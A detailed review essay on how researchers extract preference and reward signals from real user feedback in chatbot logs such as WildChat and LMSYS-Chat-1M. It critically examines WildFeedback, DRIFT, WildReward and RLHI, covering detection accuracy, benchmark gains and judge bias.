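People don't fully agree on what counts as feedback, which limits how well any detector can score. Shi and colleagues had four expert annotators label 50 conversations, with at least two annotators for each. Their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.70 for satisfaction and 0.54 for dissatisfaction. Don-Yehiya and colleagues got 0.65 on whether a message contained feedback at all, and when both annotators saw feedback, they chose the same class 79% of the time. Liu and colleagues, using Don-Yehiya and colleagues' guidelines, got 0.70 on the same yes-or-no question, 0.74 for positive, negative or none, and 0.60 with all the classes.

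Compared with labels the annotators had agreed on through discussion, GPT-4o scored a kappa of 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.50 for dissatisfaction. Shi and colleagues fairly describe this as similar to human performance, but kappa doesn't distinguish false alarms from missed feedback. Precision is the share of flagged messages that really are feedback, and recall is the share of real feedback that the detector finds. For satisfaction, both were about 73%. For dissatisfaction, precision was 83% but recall was only 48%, so GPT-4o was usually right when it flagged a complaint but missed more than half of all complaints. Missing that many is tolerable for collecting training examples, but it means the 12.8% is probably an undercount.

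It's also unclear whether these scores apply to the rest of WildChat. The accuracy, precision and recall imply that about 16% of the test messages expressed satisfaction and 30% dissatisfaction, but GPT-4o flagged only 1.3% and 4.4% in the whole collection. The 50 test conversations were unusually long, with more than ten messages each against an average of about four, and Liu and colleagues' counts show that feedback is concentrated in long conversations. Precision tends to fall as a signal becomes rarer, so the precision scores of 73% and 83% may be too high for a typical conversation.

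Don-Yehiya and colleagues had an open model, Mixtral-8x7B, copy out the exact passages containing feedback. It returned 134 passages, of which 58 matched the 101 that the human reader had marked, for a precision of 43% and a recall of 58%. When the feedback class also had to be right, precision fell to 28% and recall to 38%.

Some of the mismatches are debatable. One user, after the chatbot had explained how it works, asked "Can I make you on my own computer?" Mixtral labelled this a request for clarification, while the human reader considered it a new question. Don-Yehiya and colleagues think such errors still carry some useful signal. They then ran the detector on all 334,319 LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations that were long enough and extracted 173,859 examples. If precision stayed at 43%, a human reader would accept about 75,000 of these as feedback.

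The list of classes was essential. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed it and asked only for passages that revealed the user's satisfaction, Mixtral returned 693 passages, none of which matched the human labels. Many were users' opening requests, written before there was any answer to react to. Asking the model to rate its confidence didn't help either, because it gave the top score to over 96% of its findings.

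Liu and colleagues wrote a new prompt with worked examples and gave it to GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model. On short excerpts that ended in feedback, the model detected the feedback 69% of the time. On whole conversations, where it had to judge every message after the first, its recall fell to 36%, with a precision of 61%. On the same conversations, the earlier prompt from Don-Yehiya and colleagues had lower recall (27%) but higher precision (76%).

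These results are rough. Liu and colleagues report that their prompt was 41.6% accurate at detecting whether a message contained feedback, but 55.4% accurate at classifying it as positive, negative or neither. A correct answer to the second question implies a correct answer to the first, so they can't have scored the two tests in the same way.

### The problem of rare praise

Because praise is rare, a detector can classify nearly every message correctly even though most of the messages it flags as praise are not. Peng and colleagues found praise in 1% of follow-up messages, or 100 in 10,000. Suppose a detector finds 70 of those 100 and wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,900, which is 198. Only 70 of the 268 messages it flags, or 26%, are praise.

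This detector classifies about 97.7% of messages correctly. A program that never reported praise would be right 99% of the time, so accuracy is not very informative here. If praise were ten times as common, the same detector would find 700 cases and make 180 false reports, for a precision of 80%. To reach 90% precision when praise makes up 1% of messages, it could make only about 8 false reports among the 9,900 other messages.

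The invented numbers are close to what Liu and colleagues measured. On whole conversations, their prompt detected praise with 26% precision and found only 32% of the cases. Most of the messages it wrongly labeled as praise were probably neutral, because Don-Yehiya and colleagues' detector never confused praise with any of the negative classes, although they tested it on only nine cases of praise.

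To reduce false reports, Peng and colleagues told their model to label a message neutral unless there was strong evidence otherwise. This misses some real feedback, which is a reasonable trade when the log is large. They checked 200 of the first batch of labels by hand and describe the accuracy for negative and positive messages as high. If they sampled those 200 in proportion to how often each label occurred, though, only about two would have been positive.

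### Why users stay silent

Satisfied users have little reason to say so. Don-Yehiya and colleagues point out that correcting a chatbot may get the user a better answer, while thanking it has no practical benefit. Jin and colleagues add that people often end the conversation once they have what they want, so the data rarely shows their satisfaction.

Dissatisfied users are often silent too. To find out why, Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 people for half an hour each about chatbot conversations that had gone wrong. Eleven were experienced users from technology companies and universities, and five, including school teachers and retired people, had rarely used chatbots for complex tasks. The researchers analysed the interviews using the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims, which describe how people cooperate in conversation by staying relevant, truthful, clear and suitably informative. They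 identified four barriers to good feedback, and both the chatbot and the user contribute to each one.

The barrier of common ground arises when a chatbot loses track of the task, which ten of the 16 participants had experienced. Correcting it repeatedly is tiring, so people open a new chat, and the old conversation ends without any explanation of what went wrong. The barrier of verifiability comes from invented facts and sources. Checking an answer, or whether a correction had any effect, takes effort, so busy users settle for what one of them called "a gut check" and can't give feedback on the errors they miss.

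The barrier of communication arises when users know something is wrong but can't put it into words. Chatbots make this worse because they seldom ask what the user meant. One participant said, "I can't phrase it so the model understands". The barrier of informativeness concerns how much information is given. Chatbots leave out things the user asked for or change things nobody mentioned, and users respond with as little as possible, often by sending the same request again. Several participants admitted to doing this out of laziness.

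When these tactics fail, people try another chatbot or finish the job themselves. One participant said it was faster to accept a "sub-optimal reply and fix it manually" than to keep prompting. In a log, that conversation looks the same as one where the user left satisfied. Inexperienced users gave up especially often, and some of them hadn't realised that they could tell a chatbot what was wrong with its answer. The interviews help explain why users don't give feedback, but 16 people are too few to estimate how often each reason applies.

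In a second study, Sharma and colleagues tested whether a better interface would improve users' feedback. Twenty people each did two writing tasks, one with ChatGPT and one with FeedbackGPT, a similar chat window. In FeedbackGPT, users could also comment on particular passages, compare versions side by side, or open a panel where the chatbot asked what they wanted changed. The share of feedback messages that referred to the task's goal rose from 32% with ChatGPT to 58% with FeedbackGPT, and the share that said specifically what to change rose from 66% to 91%. The average message grew from 242 to 585 characters.

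The tools had no significant effect on how clearly people expressed themselves. Participants found it easier to give feedback with FeedbackGPT, but they didn't rate their productivity or the finished text any higher, and some mentioned the extra mental effort. The study also required at least 20 minutes on each task, so participants couldn't give up as quickly as they might at home. Even so, the size of the change suggests that feedback in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M is sparse and vague partly because people wrote it in plain chat windows.

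## How does WildFeedback turn complaints into training data, and what did it gain?

A complaint identifies only the rejected answer in a preference pair, so WildFeedback uses a language model to read the complaint and write the answer the user seems to have wanted. Shi and colleagues trained three small models on these pairs, and all three improved. But they improved nearly as much when trained on AI labels, so the gain from using real user feedback is much smaller than the total improvement.

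### From a complaint to a preference pair

In an invented example, a user asks a chatbot for a packing list for a week in Norway and gets six paragraphs of travel advice. The user writes, "I asked for a list. Also, I'm going in January." GPT-4o labels this message as dissatisfaction. It then reads the whole conversation, with a prompt to find where the user first made the request and to describe the user's preferences in full sentences, based on the feedback. Here it might write that the user wants a list instead of paragraphs, and that the list should suit winter weather.

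The conversation up to the criticised answer becomes the prompt of a new preference pair, and the six paragraphs become the dispreferred answer. To get the preferred answer, Shi and colleagues have a model answer the request again with the summary of preferences as its system prompt, the instructions a model reads before the conversation.

Shi and colleagues also add the instruction "The response should be safe", because some users want explicit or otherwise harmful content. They use OpenAI's moderation tool to remove some conversations, but admit that these precautions aren't foolproof.

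Praise contributes less than complaints do. GPT-4o can use it when summarising a user's preferences, but the praised answer doesn't become the preferred response in a preference pair.

The training prompt contains the conversation but not the summary, which limits what a model can properly learn. In the example, the user asked for a list and got paragraphs, so the pair rewards following the request more closely. But the user hadn't mentioned January in the request, so rewarding a winter packing list rewards a lucky guess, when a better reply might have been to ask about the dates. Half of the dissatisfaction signals that annotators found were requests for revision, and presumably many of these added wishes that the user hadn't yet mentioned.

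### The GPT-4 version and the on-policy version

Shi and colleagues built two versions of the dataset. In the GPT-4 version, the dispreferred answer is the one the user complained about, and GPT-4o writes the preferred one. The two answers differ in more than how well they meet the user's wishes, because GPT-4o is also newer and generally better than most of the models that wrote WildChat's answers.

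In the on-policy version, the model in training writes both answers, one without the summary and one with it. This removes the difference between writers, but no user has seen either answer. The user complained about ChatGPT's six paragraphs, but Phi 3 might have written a good list even without the summary.

Shi and colleagues checked whether the preferred answers were better by having GPT-4o compare the two answers in 500 randomly chosen pairs, using the summary as a checklist. The answers GPT-4o had rewritten matched the user's preferences more than 70% of the time, but those from the smaller models did so only about half the time. The researchers therefore discarded the on-policy pairs that failed this comparison, which left 11,509 for Qwen 2, 10,659 for LLaMA 3 and 9,194 for Phi 3.

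WildFeedback kept all 20,281 pairs in its GPT-4 version. GPT-4o found dissatisfaction in only 13,582 conversations, so some conversations must have supplied more than one pair. Because every pair was kept, as many as 6,000 may have a "preferred" answer that GPT-4o wouldn't have chosen using the checklist.

### How it differs from other preference data

Shi and colleagues describe WildFeedback as the first multi-turn dataset of preference pairs from real conversations between people and language models, but whether it was first depends on whether paid conversations count as real. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues built the dataset now known as HH-RLHF by having crowdworkers hold open-ended conversations with Anthropic's models and choose between two answers at every step. Like WildChat's users, the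 crowdworkers judged replies to their own messages. But Anthropic was paying them to think of something to ask, so they had less at stake in the answer.

Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues (2023) built *OpenAssistant Conversations* almost entirely without a chatbot. More than 13,500 volunteers wrote both sides of conversations in 35 languages and ranked the replies. A few very active volunteers contributed a large part of the data.

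Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) took over 95% of the prompts in *HelpSteer2* from real user conversations in ShareGPT, which also supplied about a third of UltraFeedback's prompts. They removed prompts containing programming code because their annotators lacked the expertise to judge the answers. In longer conversations, they replaced ChatGPT's replies with text from one of Nvidia's own models to avoid licensing problems, so the later user messages respond to answers that are no longer there.

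| Dataset | Who wrote the prompts | Who judged the answers | Multi-turn | Average prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | The same crowdworkers | Yes | 186 tokens |
| OpenAssistant | Volunteers | Volunteers, by ranking | Yes | 168 tokens |
| HelpSteer2 | Mostly ChatGPT users | About 1,000 US annotators, at least three per answer | 29% of prompts | 713 characters (roughly 180 tokens) |
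| UltraFeedback | Various instruction datasets | GPT-4 | No | 159 tokens |
| WildFeedback, GPT-4 version | WildChat users | The user rejected one answer; GPT-4o wrote the other | Yes | 929 tokens |

WildFeedback's prompts are about five times as long as those in the other datasets, partly because they include earlier exchanges in the conversation. It is also the only dataset in the table judged by people who had asked the questions for their own purposes. But each of them saw only one of the two answers, while the crowdworkers, volunteers and annotators for the other datasets compared or rated all the answers.

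### Training and baselines

Shi and colleagues published the final version of WildFeedback in July 2026, at the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics, but the models they trained date from 2024. They used small open models from Microsoft (Phi 3), Meta (LLaMA 3) and Alibaba (Qwen 2) that could already follow instructions.

Each model went through the preferred answers once in supervised fine-tuning, then through the pairs once in DPO, with β at 0.1. The two stages took about 8 and 24 hours of computing on an A100 graphics processor. The learning rate sets how much each training step changes the model. At the rate from an earlier project, the models stopped producing sensible text after a few dozen steps, so Shi and colleagues had to cut the rate for fine-tuning to a quarter of that.

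For comparison, WildFeedback also trained the same three models on UltraFeedback. It kept only the UltraFeedback prompts and generated new answers, because the original answers came from outdated models. In the GPT-4 version of this baseline, GPT-4o wrote two answers to each of 20,000 prompts and picked the better one. In the on-policy version, the model in training wrote five answers, GPT-4o picked the best, and the dispreferred answer was chosen at random from the other four. This is a much fairer baseline than the original UltraFeedback would have been, because models of the same quality write the preferred answers in both datasets.

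Shi and colleagues tested the resulting models on three public benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 questions and scores a model by how often an LLM judge prefers its answers to those of a fixed baseline model. Its length-controlled score corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. Arena-Hard works in a similar way with 500 harder, mostly technical questions. MT-Bench has 80 questions, and an LLM judge scores each answer out of ten.

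### What the benchmarks show

In the table, the WildFeedback result comes before the slash and the UltraFeedback result after it. Bold marks where UltraFeedback did better.

| Model and data | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | AlpacaEval 2, raw (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 3, as released | 24.3 | 17.4 | 15.4 | 7.32 |
| Phi 3, on-policy | 29.0 / 27.2 | 27.1 / 25.9 | 30.1 / 28.7 | 7.42 / 7.40 |
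| Phi 3, GPT-4 | 34.9 / 32.5 | 36.6 / **38.4** | 32.4 / 30.5 | 7.75 / 7.68 |
| LLaMA 3, as released | 22.9 | 22.6 | 20.6 | 7.10 |
| LLaMA 3, on-policy | 30.1 / 28.8 | 29.6 / **34.1** | 22.1 / 20.2 | 7.15 / 7.04 |
| LLaMA 3, GPT-4 | 34.2 / 32.2 | 42.8 / **43.2** | 32.9 / 32.6 | 7.57 / 7.49 |
| Qwen 2, as released | 28.7 | 26.0 | 24.9 | 7.55 |
| Qwen 2, on-policy | 42.6 / 38.3 | 34.4 / 34.2 | 36.1 / 29.2 | 8.02 / 7.72 |
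| Qwen 2, GPT-4 | 39.4 / **40.6** | 33.5 / 32.5 | 27.9 / 27.6 | 7.60 / **7.66** |

Shi and colleagues highlight Phi 3, whose length-controlled win rate rose from 24.3% to 34.9% with the GPT-4 version of WildFeedback. But UltraFeedback raised the same model to 32.5%, so about 8 of the 10.6 points did not require user feedback. The other models follow much the same pattern. Averaged over the six comparisons, UltraFeedback raised this rate by 8.0 points and WildFeedback by 9.7.

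Shi and colleagues say their models "consistently outperform" those trained on UltraFeedback, but WildFeedback did better in 19 of the 24 comparisons. Three of the five exceptions are raw win rates on AlpacaEval 2, and WildFeedback led in all three once the benchmark corrected for length. The UltraFeedback models probably wrote longer answers, which isn't much of an advantage for a user. Length can't explain the other two exceptions, which both involve Qwen 2 in the GPT-4 version, where UltraFeedback led by 1.2 points on the length-controlled score and by 0.06 on MT-Bench.

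Many of the 24 differences are small enough to be noise. Two points on AlpacaEval 2 is about 16 of 805 questions, and WildFeedback's lead on Arena-Hard was only 0.3 points for two of the models trained on GPT-4o's answers. Its clearest win was with the on-policy version of Qwen 2, where it led by 6.9 points on Arena-Hard and 4.3 on the length-controlled score. WildFeedback did better in 11 of the 12 on-policy comparisons, using only about 9,000 to 12,000 pairs per model, and in 8 of the 12 with GPT-4o's answers.

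The benchmarks favour WildFeedback slightly, but they don't show why, because the two datasets differ in their prompts as well as their labels. WildFeedback's prompts are longer and come from real conversations in which a chatbot failed to satisfy the user. Training on such prompts might help models even if the complaints were ignored. One could test this by having GPT-4o choose between new answers to the WildFeedback prompts without seeing the users' reactions, then training on those pairs. None of Shi and colleagues' five configurations does this.

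### A test built from complaints

Public benchmarks use an LLM judge's general sense of quality, so Shi and colleagues built a test closer to what users had asked for. They set aside conversations from users who didn't appear in the training data and sorted the requests into 70 clusters. They took the 10 requests with the most typical preferences from each cluster, a choice that favours majority tastes. Removing duplicates and nonsensical tasks left 540 test items.

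GPT-4o compares two models' answers to each item and can rate one much better or slightly better than the other, or rate them equal. In one condition it sees only the conversation and the answers, and in the other it also gets a checklist, the summary of what the original user turned out to want. For the Norwegian trip, GPT-4o would use the checklist to look for a list and for winter clothing.

Shi and colleagues adapted this from *WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 1,024 difficult requests from WildChat. Lin, Deng and colleagues reason that even people find it hard to say which of two answers is better without a common standard, so they give the judge 5 to 10 specific questions for each task. For example, one user asked for an essay of more than 1,200 words on the G20 summit, and one of the questions is whether the essay is that long.

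Without the checklist, LLaMA 3 trained on the GPT-4 version beat its UltraFeedback counterpart on 45.5% of the WildFeedback test, lost on 38.8%, and tied on the rest. That is about 246 wins and 210 losses, and if the two models were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur about one time in ten. With the checklist, the win rate rose to 50.8%.

Shi and colleagues take the increase as evidence that their models better match what users want. The checklist also made GPT-4o more likely to choose the rewritten answers in the training data. GPT-4o may judge by its own preferences unless it is given the user's, or the checklist may simply steer it towards the answers generated from its own summaries.

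### Is the test circular?

GPT-4o wrote both the summaries that shaped the training answers and the summaries used as checklists in the test. It also judged the test and, for the on-policy version, used checklists to decide which training pairs to keep. A mistake that GPT-4o makes consistently could therefore affect the training and the test in the same direction.

If GPT-4o tended to read any complaint as a wish for more detail, the preferred answers in the training data would be more detailed, and the test checklists would require it. A model trained on WildFeedback would then beat the UltraFeedback model, which was trained without GPT-4o's summaries of what users wanted, whether or not users had wanted more detail.

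The objection has limits. The test users and conversations are separate from those in training, so the models can't have memorised the checklists. WildFeedback's LLaMA 3 was also ahead when the judge had no checklist, though not by a convincing margin. And a summary of an actual complaint surely contains some information about what the user wanted. Still, the test measures how well a model anticipates GPT-4o's reading of complaints, so it is only as good as that reading. Shi and colleagues had people check the detection of feedback and the checklist judging, but not the accuracy of the summaries.

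Six expert annotators used the checklists to compare answers to 200 conversations, with at least two annotators for each. GPT-4o agreed with the humans 57.14% of the time, and the humans agreed with each other 63.27% of the time. The corresponding kappas of 0.372 and 0.436 imply that guessing would produce agreement in about a third of cases. With 200 conversations, each percentage has a margin of error of around seven points, so it's fair of Shi and colleagues to call GPT-4o roughly on par with humans. But people using the same checklist still disagreed more than a third of the time, so the checklist doesn't make the choice between two answers obvious.

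If these disagreements are random mistakes by the judge, they push the score towards an even split, so the real gap between the models would be larger than the measured one. If the mistakes favour a particular style, they could create a gap where none exists.

Shi and colleagues defend their method by noting that WildBench's results match human judgement well. WildBench's pairwise scores do correlate at 0.98 with human ratings from Chatbot Arena, but that correlation is based on the overall scores of top-ranking models. Averaging over a thousand tasks can produce a good ranking even if the judge gets many individual tasks wrong, as long as the mistakes cancel out. Lin and colleagues also took precautions that WildFeedback lacks. They combined checklists from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus to avoid depending on one model, and people reviewed the results.

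There is direct evidence that a judge's mistakes can favour models trained on related data. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of the same small model on answers written by different large models, then had the large models judge the copies against each other. For example, if a copy trained on GPT-4o's answers wins 60% of its comparisons when GPT-4o is the judge but 40% when Google's Gemini is, its average win rate is 50%, and its win rate under GPT-4o is a fifth higher than that average. The leakage score is the mean of this relative increase and the equivalent one for the copy trained on Gemini's answers.

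With Mistral-7B as the small model, the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 was 23.6%, averaged over Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2. It was about zero for GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3, so the bias doesn't affect every pair of models. The score fell to 8.9% when the judge was a different model from the same series, such as GPT-4 Turbo in place of GPT-4o. It also fell, to 5.2%, when Li and colleagues trained the small model with DPO on the large models' preferences instead of fine-tuning it on their answers. Style seems to matter a lot, since rewriting the answers in a neutral style roughly halved the leakage between GPT and Gemini in a later test.

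In the GPT-4 version of WildFeedback, models are fine-tuned on GPT-4o's answers, and GPT-4o also judges MT-Bench and the checklist test. GPT-4 Turbo, from the same series, judges AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. Some of Phi 3's rise from 24.3% to 34.9% may therefore come from sounding more like GPT-4 models. The comparison with UltraFeedback is less affected, since that baseline also learned from GPT-4o's answers and should get a similar boost.

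The on-policy models are even less exposed to this problem because they learned from their own answers, though GPT-4o helped choose them. WildFeedback's lead over UltraFeedback is also most consistent in these models. Their benchmark results are therefore better evidence for WildFeedback than the checklist test, even though that test was meant to represent users more directly. Asking the users would be better than either, but the WildChat transcripts are anonymous, so nobody can ask the person going to Norway which of the two packing lists they prefer.

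## What other methods learn from what users say or do next?

WildFeedback has GPT-4o turn a complaint into a description of what the user wanted, and a model then writes a better answer from that description. Other methods use less or more of the user's message. When a traveller who got six paragraphs about Norway replies, "I asked for a list. Also, I'm going in January," the simplest methods record only that the answer failed. Others grade the reaction, rewrite the answer using a profile of the user, or identify which words in the original answer the complaint counts against. Developers can also ignore the message and track mouse movements instead.

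### Keeping only the verdict

Don-Yehiya and colleagues extracted about 174,000 reactions from LMSYS-Chat-1M, with roughly 15 negative ones for every positive one. In training, they used only whether each reaction was positive or negative and ignored what else the user had written.

Their first experiment fine-tuned three pretrained-only models, with 1.4, 2.8 and 7 billion parameters, on 8,448 answers that users had praised. For each model, a human annotator compared 100 pairs of answers without knowing which came from the fine-tuned version, and preferred that version in 69%, 81.5% and 77% of cases, respectively.

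Training a pretrained model on almost any chatbot's answers makes it better at chatting, whether or not users liked those answers. To control for this, Don-Yehiya and colleagues fine-tuned the largest model on the same number of randomly chosen conversations. With GPT-4 as the judge, this model beat the pretrained model 75% of the time, compared with 78% for the model trained on praised answers. With two reward models as judges, the differences were four and six points. So the praise helped, but much less than the win rates over the pretrained model suggest.

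Next they added complaints, using KTO because the praised and criticised answers belonged to different prompts. They kept only complaints in which the user pointed out an error, and discarded some of those so that complaints wouldn't greatly outnumber praise. This raised the largest model's win rate by another one to four points, depending on the judge.

This method treats the traveller's message the same as "that's wrong". Training makes the six paragraphs less likely but doesn't teach the model that a list would have been better.

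### A fresh answer for every complaint

*DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) relies almost entirely on complaints, since they are plentiful and praise is rare. The answer a user criticised becomes the dispreferred half of a preference pair, and the model in training writes a new answer to the same request as the preferred half. After one pass of DPO, the updated model writes new preferred answers, and the cycle repeats. The method needs neither a stronger model nor a reward model, but it doesn't check whether the new answer is better than the one the user rejected.

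Wang and colleagues base their argument for this design on how DPO learns. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the dispreferred one. The update is scaled by σ(−s), where s is the expression in the brackets of the DPO loss. This factor starts at 0.5, when s is 0, and falls to about 0.02 when s reaches 4. If the model writes both answers, they tend to become alike as it improves, and the increase for one nearly cancels the decrease for the other. An answer that an older chatbot wrote stays different, so the model can still learn from the pair.

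They tested DRIFT on the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. On WildBench, the test of difficult requests from WildChat, two rounds with about 11,000 complaints raised the smaller model's score from 48.7 to 51.7 and the larger one's from 55.1 to 58.3. They compared DRIFT with two other methods. SPIN uses praised answers from the log as the preferred ones and the model's own as the dispreferred ones. It lowered the scores to 37.9 and 44.0, probably because the praised answers came from ChatGPT models that were weaker than Qwen2.5. In iterative DPO, the model writes both answers but sees the complaint only when writing the preferred one. With all the complaints, this method left both models worse than before.

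DRIFT did not win every comparison, although Wang and colleagues say it did. With a smaller set of about 4,000 examples, iterative DPO took the 14-billion-parameter model to 47.3 on AlpacaEval 2's length-controlled score, while DRIFT reached 45.4. But DRIFT was more stable. In a longer run with the smaller model, its WildBench score rose until the fourth round and then levelled off, while the other two methods peaked in the first. On two standard tests, DRIFT also didn't make models more toxic or easier to talk into harmful answers.

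It's less clear that the gains came from the users. DRIFT worked equally well when Wang and colleagues took the dispreferred answers from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 judged the answers. The best WildBench gain, averaged over the two models, was 3.2 points with either dataset. It also didn't matter much whether the model could see the complaint when it wrote the fresh answer. DRIFT may work mainly because today's model writes better than the older one whose answers it learns to avoid. Repeating the experiment with answers that nobody had complained about would show how much the complaints contribute.

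The data includes 491 conversations in which a user complained about one answer and was satisfied with the next. These are unusual because the same user judged both answers. Wang and colleagues used these pairs as a warm-up before the main training. Training on the pairs alone raised the smaller model's length-controlled score on AlpacaEval 2 from 39.7 to 42.1, and two rounds of DRIFT with all the complaints brought it only to 42.7. However, the pairs alone barely changed the model's WildBench score.

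### Grading the reaction

A reward model can apply what it learns from users to requests that no user has reacted to. Peng and colleagues trained one, called WildReward, on 186,000 answers from WildChat. They discarded users' reactions that they couldn't classify as good or bad, then sorted the rest into four levels. Level 1 is outright rejection, level 2 is correcting an error, level 3 is interested engagement with the answer, and level 4 is clear satisfaction.

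They relabelled 12,310 neutral cases as positive because the user had reacted well to a closely related exchange within two turns. The new label was right in 18 of the 20 cases they checked by hand. They also corrected the labels on a few hundred complaints about justified refusals.

Most reward models learn from pairs, but each of these answers stands alone with its level. WildReward therefore estimates three probabilities for each answer: that its level y is above 1, above 2 and above 3. Training minimises

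$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{k=1}^{3}\Big[\mathbb{1}(y>k)\log P(y>k) + \mathbb{1}(y\le k)\log\big(1-P(y>k)\big)\Big]$$

where the symbol 𝟙 stands for 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 if it isn't. The answer's score is

$$R = 1 + P(y>1) + P(y>2) + P(y>3)$$

Suppose the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1. The score is then 1 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 2.6, between a correction (level 2) and interested engagement (level 3). The loss grows with the size of the mistake. It is 0.72 if the user showed interest, 1.13 if they corrected the answer, and 3.32 if they rejected it outright (level 1).

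The score is the model's average expected level, so it treats the four levels as evenly spaced, although the loss requires no such spacing. A step from rejection to correction counts as much as a step from correction to interest, and nothing in the users' messages supports that.

Reward models are usually tested on pairs of answers for which the better one is already known. The table compares the 8-billion-parameter WildReward with eight other reward models that learned from preference pairs. The right-hand column gives the eight models' highest score on each test, which is a demanding standard because the top-scoring model changes from row to row.

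| Test | WildReward (%) | Best of the other eight (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 86.0 | 95.1 |
| RM-Bench, easy | 83.5 | 92.2 |
| RM-Bench, normal | 78.4 | 80.0 |
| RM-Bench, hard | **69.7** | 62.8 |
| PPE, human preference | 62.5 | 64.6 |
| PPE, correctness | **65.6** | 64.4 |
| JudgeBench | 66.0 | 70.2 |

On RewardBench, WildReward beat only one of the eight models it was compared with. It did best on the hard version of RM-Bench, where style and length favour the wrong answer, and on PPE's correctness test. Peng and colleagues suggest this is because users complain when an answer is long and wrong. WildReward did not lead on predicting which answers people prefer, which is odd for a model trained on people's reactions.

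The comparison can't establish whether this explanation is right, because WildReward is built on Qwen3, from 2025, while the others are built on models from 2024, such as Llama 3 and Gemma 2. A newer model may already be more accurate on facts. Training Qwen3 on ordinary preference pairs would separate the effect of the data from that of the model.

The gap between the scores WildReward gives two answers is a good indicator of how likely its preference is to be correct. When Peng and colleagues converted this gap into a confidence level, it differed from the actual accuracy by 2.8 percentage points on average, compared with 8.8 for ArmoRM, one of the eight other models. When they kept only the half of the pairs with the largest gaps, accuracy rose from 78% to about 87%. Developers could therefore use WildReward for clear cases and pass the close ones to people or a stronger model.

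Peng and colleagues used WildReward to train the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 20,000 prompts. When they generated four answers to each prompt in advance and paired the best with the worst, the model's average on six benchmarks hardly changed, from 58.1 to 58.6. When the model wrote eight new answers to each prompt during training, the average reached 62.6. The same procedure with another reward model, ArmoRM, reached 60.4, so using new answers made more difference than the choice of reward model.

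### When users thank the chatbot for failing

Grading depends on reading users' reactions correctly, and people are often polite even when an assistant fails. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) tested what happens when a model repeatedly learns from failures mistaken for successes because the customer was polite. Small Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, acted as shopping assistants in a simulated web shop, and another language model played the customer. Each night, the assistant trained on the day's attempts that a judge had accepted as successes.

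The judge was a separate small model that read the user's reaction but never saw the result. Kongsilp trained the first version mainly on Peng and colleagues' labelled reactions. It gave the top score to "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own", with confidence above 0.9. The second version learned from a larger model's labels on more varied data, but still counted some cases where users politely gave up as successes. With the second version, three of five runs collapsed after the assistant trained on failures it had counted as successes on the first night.

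A third version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of its five runs stayed close to those of an assistant that learned from the true outcomes. But clear verdicts were scarce, and by day 60 the assistant did no better than one that judged its own work. Across 97 two-week runs in the shop, the share of failures among the lessons correlated at −0.81 with the final result.

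In another test, the customers couldn't see whether the assistant had completed the task. The judge read their reactions correctly, yet 80% of the accepted lessons were failures that customers had thanked the assistant for. The customers were simulated and the models were very small, so the collapse rates are weak evidence about commercial chatbots. But the result of this test doesn't depend much on model size, because no judge can infer from users' messages what the users didn't know.

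### Rewrites and personas

Reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI), developed by Jin and colleagues at Meta, uses both the content of a user's message and what their earlier conversations show. A language model summarises each user's history as a persona, such as someone who likes numbers and concrete evidence. RLHI uses these personas in two ways.

In the version with user-guided rewrites, the model revises an answer in light of the user's next message. The revision becomes the preferred answer and the original the dispreferred one. The traveller's answer would become a list, perhaps with a warm coat on it. This resembles WildFeedback, except that the training prompt includes the persona. The model can therefore learn to use information that it will still have after training, provided the developer continues to supply a persona.

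The version with user-based rewards doesn't need a reaction to the answer. For each request, the model writes 64 candidate answers, and a reward model scores them, taking the persona into account. The highest- and lowest-scoring candidates form a preference pair. A user's past complaints can therefore influence training on a request that got no feedback.

Jin and colleagues didn't want to train on OpenAI's output, so they kept only the users' messages from WildChat and had Llama 3.1 write new replies. A user's complaint may therefore be about a fault in ChatGPT's answer that Llama's replacement doesn't have.

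To test the results, they held out the last five conversations of 100 WildChat users. OpenAI's o3 then judged whether each new answer suited the user better than ChatGPT's original. The table gives the win rates for tests with no persona in the prompt, along with scores on two standard benchmarks.

| Llama 3.1 (8B) | Win rate with held-out users (%) | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | Arena-Hard |
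|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 32.5 | 20.9 | 21.3 |
| Trained on new answers written without the user's feedback | 46.3 | 34.7 | 50.0 |
| Trained on user-guided rewrites | 52.0 | 35.2 | 51.2 |
| Trained on rewards without a persona | 47.9 | 77.0 | 64.4 |
| Trained on user-based rewards | 51.3 | 77.9 | 64.3 |

About 70% of the improvement from user-guided rewrites on held-out users appeared without the feedback. User information made almost no difference to either method on the standard benchmarks, which is reasonable because those tests aren't designed around a particular user. The largest effect was on personalisation. When the prompts at test time included a persona, o3 judged the rewrites better suited to the user than ChatGPT's answer 62.5% of the time, compared with 54.6% for the model trained without feedback.

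LLM judges may also miss some of the information in user feedback. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) found in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that these judges often fail to prefer the answer that fixed the user's problem.

Jin and colleagues asked ten people to judge 50 turns each. They preferred the model trained on user-guided rewrites to the original Llama 72.6% of the time, and the one trained on user-based rewards 74.0% of the time. These judgments are better evidence of improvement in the answers than o3's verdicts. But because both models were compared with Llama as released, we can't separate the effect of user information from that of the rest of the training. The ten people were also judging answers to other people's requests, as hired annotators do.

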